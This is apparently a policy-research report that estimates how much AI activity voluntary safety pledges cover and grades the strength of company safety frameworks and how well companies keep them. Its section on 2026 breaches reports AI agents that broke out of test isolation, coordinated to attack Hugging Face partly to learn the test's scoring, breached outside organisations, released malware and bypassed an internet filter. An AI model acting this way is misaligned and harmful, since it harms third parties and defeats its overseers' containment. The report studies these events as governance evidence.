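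Those shares could be slightly too low because they count all Chinese users as outside the pledges, even those who use Zhipu's chatbot, and use ChatGPT's weekly user count, which is smaller than its monthly one. They could also be slightly too high because they omit people outside China who use DeepSeek's app. Even so, 63 per cent is well above the middle estimates by tokens, so pledges cover a larger share of the people who use chatbots than of the text and video that AI systems process.

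Measuring by revenue also raises coverage, because tokens cost much more outside China. CAICT found an average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models in 2026, after adjusting for different billing methods, compared with 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models launched that year. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) gives the ratio as about 8.7 to 1. The table prices each token from a signatory outside China at 8.7 times the Chinese price, and again at an invented 3 times. It prices all other tokens at the Chinese price.

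| Weight | China at 500 | China at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 33% | 52% |
| Tokens valued at 3 to 1 | 58% | 76% |
| Tokens valued at 8.7 to 1 | 80% | 90% |

The figure in the last row is too high because CAICT's foreign price covers newly launched models, while much of Google's traffic runs on its cheaper Flash models or inside free products such as Search. A ratio nearer 3 to 1 is more believable for the whole market, but no published data confirm it.

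Company accounts can't replace this calculation, because they credit revenue to whoever sells the model. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, but that includes rent from other AI companies that train and run their own models on Google's chips. Adding Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI's would count some of the same sales twice.

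Chinese sellers also offer competitors' models. In November, ByteDance's office agent, Doubao Work, added models from Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek for all its users, according to IT之家's *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型，同步上线额度消耗倍率与限时优惠*. A customer who picks Zhipu's model there is using a Seoul signatory's model, but a survey of company spending would probably record a payment to ByteDance.

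### Self-hosted models and on-device use

Company totals leave out models that people run on their own servers and laptops. Google, for example, designed its small open Gemma models to run on local devices, where it can't count what they produce. Pichai reported that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times by July 2026, up from about 500 million in April.

Use on personal devices is probably small when measured in tokens. If 100 million people each ran a model on a laptop for an hour a day at 20 tokens a second, they would generate 7.2 trillion tokens a day, about 1 per cent of the middle estimate with China at 500 trillion.

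But if a million data-centre chips each processed 2,000 tokens a second, also an invented rate, they would handle 173 trillion a day, almost as many as ByteDance's models. Nearly 10 million H100e of compute was outside the five largest American developers' fleets at the end of 2025, and some of it runs open-weight models. CAICT may have included some of this use in its total for China, which would help explain the jump to 500 trillion, but the reports of its figure don't show whether it did.

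If self-hosted use, which is missing from these figures, made up 20 per cent of the true total, the middle estimate of 33 per cent could be as low as 27 per cent (if none of that use were covered) or as high as 47 (if all of it were). The top of that range is unlikely, because nearly half of the language-model downloads were of Qwen models, which the Seoul count leaves out. The any-pledge count includes Qwen, so Qwen's popularity would push coverage towards the top of the range.

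## Graded policies: how much the pledges require

All the coverage figures so far count a developer as either committed or uncommitted. Under the published-policy count, Cohere gets the same credit as OpenAI, although Cohere's policy sets no danger thresholds or conditions for stopping work. Several groups have therefore graded what the policies require. In the most detailed grading, the best policies meet about a third of the standard. The largest developers have since loosened their promises to stop work.

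### How graders score a policy

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) set out one of the earliest schemes, with seven criteria and grades from A to F, but did not apply it to any company. SaferAI, a French non-profit, later rated companies, at first on a five-point scale. None came close to the "strong" grade of more than 4, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that in July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 per cent and Meta 22 per cent, and that Meta had scored 14 per cent a year earlier. Part of Meta's gain may come from the change of method.

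SaferAI's fullest grading, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores all twelve published policies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governance. It adapts the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score partly reflects how young AI risk management is.

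Scorers give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. One criterion asks whether a company describes the most harm it would accept in each area of risk. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term. xAI got 50 per cent because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Meta got 75 per cent for listing the catastrophes it means to prevent in each area. Hedged wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

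One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team repeated the process until few disagreements remained. Because no two people scored the same criterion independently, the team can't calculate an agreement rate like the 94 per cent for the Net Zero Tracker's coders. It did publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check them.

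The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies from A to F on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Safety frameworks are one of six areas, and the reviewers chose how to weight the indicators within each area. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. The conversion from numbers to letters is also inconsistent, since OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.

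METR's December 2025 comparison records which of nine elements each of the twelve policies contains, but doesn't grade quality. For example, nine policies include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

### What the grades show

The table compares the three assessments, and its third column gives the average without governance. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic's policy after a major revision in February 2026, while the other two assessments cover the previous version.

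| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Without governance | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Conditions for halting development, per METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% | B− | yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C+ | yes |
| G42 | 24% | 20% | not graded | yes |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | C− | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% | C | yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16% | not graded | yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 17% | not graded | no |
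| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | no |
| Nvidia | 16% | 13% | not graded | yes |
| Magic | 11% | 11% | not graded | yes |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | not graded | no |
| Cohere | 8% | 8% | not graded | no |

The median score is 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions combined would score 75 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could adopt them now. Methods for deciding how much AI risk is acceptable are less developed, and the best provisions combined would score only 39 per cent.

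A policy can contain an element and still handle it badly. METR lists eight companies as having conditions for halting development, but five of them (Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia) scored 25 per cent or less when Stelling and colleagues graded their commitment to stop. No company scored above 50 per cent.

The two sets of grades rank the five companies they share in almost the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind swapped. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The scores also differ greatly in level. A B− is 2.7 on a scale that ends at 4.3, or 63 per cent of the maximum, whereas SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 per cent.

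The institute also graded four companies that have no published policy. Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. These companies received some credit for signing pledges, which one reviewer called "generic", and Zhipu and Alibaba received a little more for having dedicated safety teams. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the same Chinese commitments, so the any-pledge count includes both despite their different grades.

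### What makes a clause strong or weak

A note in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text gives a useful test for thresholds: "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself nearly meets this test, because an outsider with access to the company's records could check it. The threshold describes an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific. Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

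Promises to stop vary just as much. Meta writes that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues scored both clauses at 50 per cent because Meta's promise, though firmer, applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

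G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would show whether the company had followed its steps, not whether the steps worked. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside specialists would test its safeguards, but in August it replaced this with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted documents. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

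How much a policy requires also depends on who can set it aside. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Naver gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no defined decision-making authority at xAI.

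Some exceptions depend on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify a release by showing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI's policy and version 2.2 of Anthropic's have similar provisions. If every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum has defended the companies by arguing that a fixed standard penalises a careful developer when a careless one ignores it.

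### Anthropic's policy without the pause pledge

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety policy, in September 2023. Until this year it described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that language.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Strong protection against state-backed thieves moved into that category, as did the duty to make a strong argument that a model able to automate AI research is safe. The threshold for such a model also rose, from one that could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher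 at Anthropic to one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and added new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, though these "are not hard commitments". According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

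Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the strongest models. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

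They also see a drawback to dropping the promise to pause. A company that actually paused would send governments a believable warning, because pausing would hurt its own business. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would not. How much this matters depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which Williams and Freund already thought unlikely. They also point out that the promise was conditional, since from its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. They concluded that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't follow. If they are right, the earlier policy deserved less credit than its wording suggested, because Anthropic was unlikely to keep part of what it dropped in February.

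The revision does not affect any of the three counts. Anthropic had about 7.4 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share counts as covered both before and after the revision. The Future of Life Institute's overall grade for the company also stayed at C+, even though one of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

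A stricter count includes a developer only if its policy has capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. On METR's December 2025 list, six companies qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Based on the compute estimates for the five largest developers, coverage is 34 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under the Seoul and published-policy counts. Removing Anthropic after version 3.0 of its policy lowers the stricter figure to 27 per cent, although no developer's compute or signatures changed.

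The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided earlier promises to pause unilaterally. The four companies have 90 per cent of the compute held by the five developers in the chip data. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

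At Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, and it is still bound by that promise as far as a voluntary text can bind it. The text lets signatories change their approach if they explain their reasons publicly, which Anthropic did at length. But this provision concerns how a company meets the commitments, and it is hard to read it as letting a company drop one. Anthropic therefore now promises less in its own policy than in the text it signed.

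### OpenAI's policy and the Chinese commitments

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the edition that METR and Stelling et al. assessed, with the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024.

| Question | OpenAI | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Does it define danger thresholds? | Two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement | Signatories will "define realistic safety risk baselines" |
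| Must the company stop? | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, until safeguards are sufficient | No |
| Must it test models? | Yes, with methods meant to draw out a model's full abilities | Yes, with red teams before release or update |
| Do outsiders review it? | Security audits at High; outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI thinks them necessary and good testers are available | Not among the six commitments |
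| Who can make exceptions? | The company's leaders, subject to reversal by the board | No rule that would need one |
| Is one person responsible for safety? | No dedicated risk executive | Yes, with a team |

Under Stelling and colleagues' definitions, the Chinese phrase about baselines would probably score 10 per cent, the mark for a bare acknowledgement, and the lack of a duty to stop would score zero. But the Chinese text would score higher than OpenAI's on having a senior person in charge of risk, where OpenAI and seven of the other eleven companies scored zero. The Chinese promises to protect user data fall largely outside the rubric, which concerns catastrophic risks, so they would score almost nothing however firm they were.

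The Chinese text looks much less deficient when compared with Cohere's framework, the weakest Western policy. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for halting deployment or development, and the Chinese commitments also lack these. Cohere does describe how it rates the likelihood and severity of harms, which is more than the Chinese text does. But the two texts differ little on the clauses that matter most for catastrophic risk, which gives little reason for the published-policy count to include Cohere and exclude Alibaba.

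This comparison covers only voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and attributes the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to China's legal environment.

### How far to trust the grades

The criteria reflect the graders' preferences. SaferAI based its rubric on its own earlier work, which favours numerical risk limits and formal oversight. It also helped G42 write its policy, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and G42 came third. A company advised by SaferAI would naturally write what SaferAI looks for, though this doesn't prove favouritism, since anyone can check the published reasoning. G42 scored 38 per cent on governance. Without the governance criteria, it falls behind Meta and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic.

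The Future of Life Institute's index also rewards agreement with a policy position, because one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Neither affects the grade for safety frameworks, but both count towards the information-sharing area, and so towards the overall grade.

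Different rubrics can give very different scores. SaferAI gave Amazon 18 per cent, while an earlier rapid review, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, gave it 58 per cent. The two reviews graded different documents, so the rubrics can't explain the whole gap.

A policy can score higher just because it is more detailed. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74 per cent, with nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards. A company with equally good security but a one-paragraph description would score far lower. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a policy can score well for having thresholds even if they are set too high for any model to reach. Smaller developers can also promise more easily, because a company doesn't have to honour a promise to stop unless it builds a dangerous model. On 16 of the 65 criteria,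 the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers.

Penalising hedged language creates a similar problem. Anthropic's admission that it can't act alone would lower its score on a rubric that rewards firm promises, while a company that made the same promise without the caveat, and had no intention of keeping it, would lose nothing. Graders have good reason to prefer firm wording, because outsiders can hold a company to "will" but not to "may". But the score measures how much a company has exposed itself to criticism and doesn't show whether the company is sincere.

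A score of 30 per cent doesn't mean that a policy provides 30 per cent as much safety as one with full marks. The scale's steps are conventions, and nobody has shown that moving from 25 to 50 reduces risk as much as moving from 50 to 75. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that the institute's scores don't certify how safely any model performs. Cohere, which scored 8 per cent, may pose less danger than Anthropic, which scored 34, because Cohere's models are much weaker.

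An average also lets minor provisions make up for a missing essential one. If all 65 criteria had equal weight (they don't), a company that scored 50 per cent for its promise to stop would lose about 0.8 of a percentage point (50 ÷ 65) overall by deleting it, and could regain that by adding a good whistleblowing procedure. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would do better to check each of the few essential clauses, as in the stricter count above, and use the overall score only to compare policies that contain them all.

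## Observed conduct: whether the pledges are kept

A company can write a strong policy and then ignore it. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the policy also set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded. The final version, published that August, left those thresholds out, so someone reading only the current policy would not learn that an xAI model had exceeded them.

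### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed check on conduct covers commitments that predate the Seoul ones. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded fifteen companies to make eight commitments in areas such as red-teaming, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies. Three of the indicators, for example, cover the promise to protect model weights: whether the company secures the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

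A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, and the average was 53.

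Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17 per cent in their abstract and 23 per cent in their results. Changing the score of Palantir, a data-analysis company, from zero to full marks would account for the gap. At least ten companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so poor security would undermine most of the other promises. But companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, and a zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence.

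High scores can be just as misleading. Watermarking, or marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, had the highest average score, 92 per cent, largely because companies that make no sound or images passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a step in the right direction even when the company's other conduct contradicted it, so Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

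Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator, which isn't evidence that OpenAI keeps its pledges better.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies do. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

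### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' one promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's list from around that time includes frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories, counting xAI's draft. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had published a summary of its practices rather than a framework, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices, not the frontier AI that the commitments address. The on-time rate was 63 per cent, or 56 per cent if xAI's draft is excluded.

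Stelling and colleagues name six companies that failed to keep their pledges, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones. The totals differ because only the second includes IBM and Samsung.

The companies had promised more than to publish a document on time. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen companies a week after the summit and found that most had missed at least one component of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although Meta and xAI had both published something. On METR's December 2025 list, 60 per cent of the twenty signatories had kept the promise if any policy counts, 45 per cent if the policy must include capability thresholds, and 30 per cent if it must also include conditions for halting both deployment and development.

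None of this changes the compute figures, because all five developers in that dataset had published at least a draft. It matters more for token counts, since Zhipu supplied about 12 per cent of the tokens in OpenRouter's top ten in October 2026. The published-policy count already excludes Zhipu for missing the deadline, so lowering its score as well would penalise it twice.

A company may also publish a framework without putting most of it into practice. In the Future of Life Institute's record of the Seoul commitments, which draws on a company survey, only Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks by June 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Anthropic and Meta had 14 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so counting only companies with substantially implemented frameworks would reduce coverage from 38 to 14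 per cent. But the institute could not verify what companies told it.

Promises without dates are much harder to check. In its latest framework, Meta promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave. It had not done so by June 2026, but it had set no deadline. After two unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers), xAI published the prompts and promised to update them regularly. The institute found that the last update was in December 2025, but people could disagree about whether a six-month gap breaks a promise to update "regularly".

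### The breaches of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

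Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had also released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Both companies signed the Seoul commitments, but it is hard to find a promise in them that either event clearly broke. No clause sets out how securely a company must contain a model during a test. Signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and neither company had deployed these agents to customers. An accident should count against a company's record only if it shows that the company broke a promise.

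OpenAI's policy comes closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. METR quotes a clause that requires "appropriate security controls" while OpenAI develops a model at the "High" danger level, and OpenAI had treated a model as High for hacking since February. Controls that let 700 agents attack another company do not seem appropriate. OpenAI could answer that the clause covers theft of the model, not what the model does during a test, and the wording allows either reading. The event is best recorded as a possible breach. Anthropic's is not, because although Anthropic was careless, its policy has no comparable clause about test environments.

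A similar event would be easier to judge from 2027, because the monitoring and audits that both companies promised in the White House Accord should be in place by then.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If deployment means release to the public, OpenAI kept its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. If giving a model to thousands of employees also counts, OpenAI may have broken the promise, unless its internal tests were enough to meet it.

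### The pauses

After the breaches, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

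OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI ended that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

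These decisions are the best evidence so far that signatories will make sacrifices for safety. They are also surprising, because neither company waited for a competitor to stop first, even though both had already weakened their promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's conduct was better than the current wording of its policy requires.

OpenAI may also have gone beyond its promises when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the danger thresholds in its policy covers a tendency to exceed instructions, although in a model that is good at hacking, that tendency and the hacking ability are closely related dangers.

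The pauses are limited evidence that the pledges are kept. The August pause, at least, lasted weeks, whereas the companies promised at Seoul to stop altogether if they could not reduce the risk. The pauses also followed an attack on another company, so fear of lawsuits and regulators could explain them as well as the pledges could. A pause before anything had gone wrong, triggered by a threshold written in advance, would be stronger evidence.

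The release of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to such a test. On 1 September OpenAI classified the model as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its policy, and two days later it began a limited release. The policy allows release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, including during development, and OpenAI restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group. So OpenAI followed its procedure, but it also judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. If the agent that got past the filter on 20 September was running on a model at the Critical level, the safeguards during training had a gap less than three weeks after the classification.

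### Who gets examined

Disclosing more makes companies look better in some of this evidence and worse in the rest. Wang and colleagues gave points only for what companies had published, so openness raised a company's score. Incident lists have the opposite bias. If two developers each have ten serious incidents a year, and one reports eight while the other reports one, a reader who counts reports would think the first developer eight times as dangerous.

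Anthropic's breaches are public because Anthropic announced them. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the July attack, because Hugging Face revealed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, but most victims would be less able than Hugging Face to detect an attack. Measuring observance by incident counts would punish companies for what they reveal and give them a reason to reveal less.

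Uncommitted developers barely appear in this evidence. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made the White House commitments, and Stelling and colleagues scored only companies with a published policy. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul. ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and Xiaomi are in none of the three studies, although Xiaomi had almost 9 per cent of the tokens in OpenRouter's October top ten.

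Two of the companies the institute scored, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek, are not on the Seoul list. Across all areas of safety, Alibaba scored 0.87 out of 4.3, above the signatories xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). DeepSeek scored 0.47, above Mistral but below xAI. Alibaba had an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, and a reviewer credited the company with having "properly addressed it". The four highest scores all belong to signatories, but those four are also among the largest and most closely watched American companies. With only two non-signatories for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from signing.

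Outside audits would help more than better scorecards. Without them, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company with careful practices and a thin policy looks the same as a careless one. California's law may also produce some evidence, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. However, what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and the prospect of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less.

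### A formula for adjusted coverage

Adjusted coverage reduces each developer's weight twice, once for a weak pledge and once for a pledge not kept:

coverage = (sum of w(i) × g(i) × k(i)) ÷ (sum of w(i))

The weights w(i) are the same as in nominal coverage, g(i) is the strength of developer i's pledge, and k(i) is how fully it has kept that pledge. Both g and k run from 0 to 1. A developer that has made no pledge has a g of 0, so it adds only to the denominator.

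For compute, the weights are Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers, which add up to 6.127 million H100e out of a world total of about 16 million. The low case takes g from Stelling and colleagues' policy scores. The high case takes g from the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks, converted to numbers and divided by 4.3, the value of an A+. Both take k from Wang and colleagues. OpenAI's contribution in the low case is:

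1,743,000 × 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 479,000 H100e

xAI never made the White House commitments and has no score, so its k is an assumption: 0 in the low case and 1 in the high case.

| Developer | Compute (thousand H100e) | g, low | g, high | k | Adjusted compute, low | Adjusted compute, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 479 | 777 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 243 | 564 |
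| Anthropic | 1,190 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 324 | 598 |
| Meta | 996 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 139 | 263 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 143 |
| **Total** | **6,127** | | | | **1,185** | **2,345** |
| **Share of 16 million** | **38%** | | | | **7%** | **15%** |

Adjusted coverage is therefore 7 to 15 per cent, compared with a nominal 38 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from weak wording in the pledges rather than from developers breaking them. If all five developers had kept their promises perfectly, adjusted coverage would still be only 10 to 18 per cent.

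One set of policy grades gives twice the result of the other. Uncertainty about compute matters less. If the five developers had 32 per cent of the world's compute instead of 38, the low case would be about 6 per cent, and if they had 47 per cent, it would be about 9.

The table's policy grades cover frontier safety policies from 2025 and 2026, but its conduct scores cover the White House commitments and stop at the end of 2024. The conduct scores leave out the Hugging Face attack, the breaches by Anthropic's models and the pauses. No published study scores how well companies have kept their frontier policies, so the White House scores are the nearest substitute.

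### Problems with multiplying the scores

The formula treats a score of 0.34 as twice as good as 0.17, although the spacing of the graders' scale is only a convention. Taking the square root of every g in the low case keeps the companies in the same order but raises adjusted coverage from 7.4 to 14.0 per cent. Because the figure depends so much on the scale, it should not appear in a headline without its method. It is more useful for tracking change, provided the rubric stays fixed.

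Multiplying the scores also risks counting one fault twice. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its policy became weaker, which lowers g. Someone who regards the change as a breach of the Seoul text would lower k too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers commented on such retreats when they graded the frameworks, so their grades already include some judgement of conduct. If both scores measured only the same faults, the smaller one would be enough. Using the smaller score for each developer gives 9 per cent in the low case and 18 in the high case, so double counting can explain only a few points of the reduction.

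Another weakness is that vague promises are easy to keep. A company that promises only to "consider" outside testing can score full marks for conduct, while one that promises yearly audits and misses a single audit cannot. The g score partly offsets this by penalising vague promises, but nobody has shown that the two effects balance.

### A pass mark instead of a product

The alternative is to set a minimum for each score and count a developer in full if it meets both minimums, and not at all otherwise. This uses the scores only to sort companies into two groups, which is closer to what the scores can support. The table applies several minimums to the low-case policy scores and the White House conduct scores. SpaceXAI has no conduct score, so it fails any test that requires one.

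| Minimum policy score | Minimum conduct score | Developers that pass | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | none | all five | 38% |
| 20% | 60% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 28% |
| 25% | 75% | OpenAI, Anthropic | 18% |
| 35% | none | none | 0% |

The Google DeepMind row shows the drawback. The company's policy score is exactly 20 per cent, so if the graders had given it 19, coverage would have dropped by 10 points on the second and third lines. Any numerical pass mark creates such jumps, and whoever sets the mark can choose almost any coverage figure between 0 and 38 per cent.

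A pass mark based on specific clauses, like the stricter count that requires thresholds and both halting conditions, is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on anyone's points scale. To cover conduct, it could also require that a developer have no confirmed breach of a specific promise. If xAI's missing model card is the only confirmed breach among the five, this wouldn't change either of the stricter count's results (34 per cent, or 27 per cent since Anthropic revised its policy), because xAI already fails for having no conditions for halting development.

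The answer then depends on whether one thinks the Hugging Face attack in July broke OpenAI's promise of appropriate security controls. If it did, OpenAI fails and coverage falls from 27 to 16 per cent, leaving only Google DeepMind and Meta. Anyone who publishes such a figure should also list the breaches behind it, so that readers who judge the attack differently can work out their own figure.
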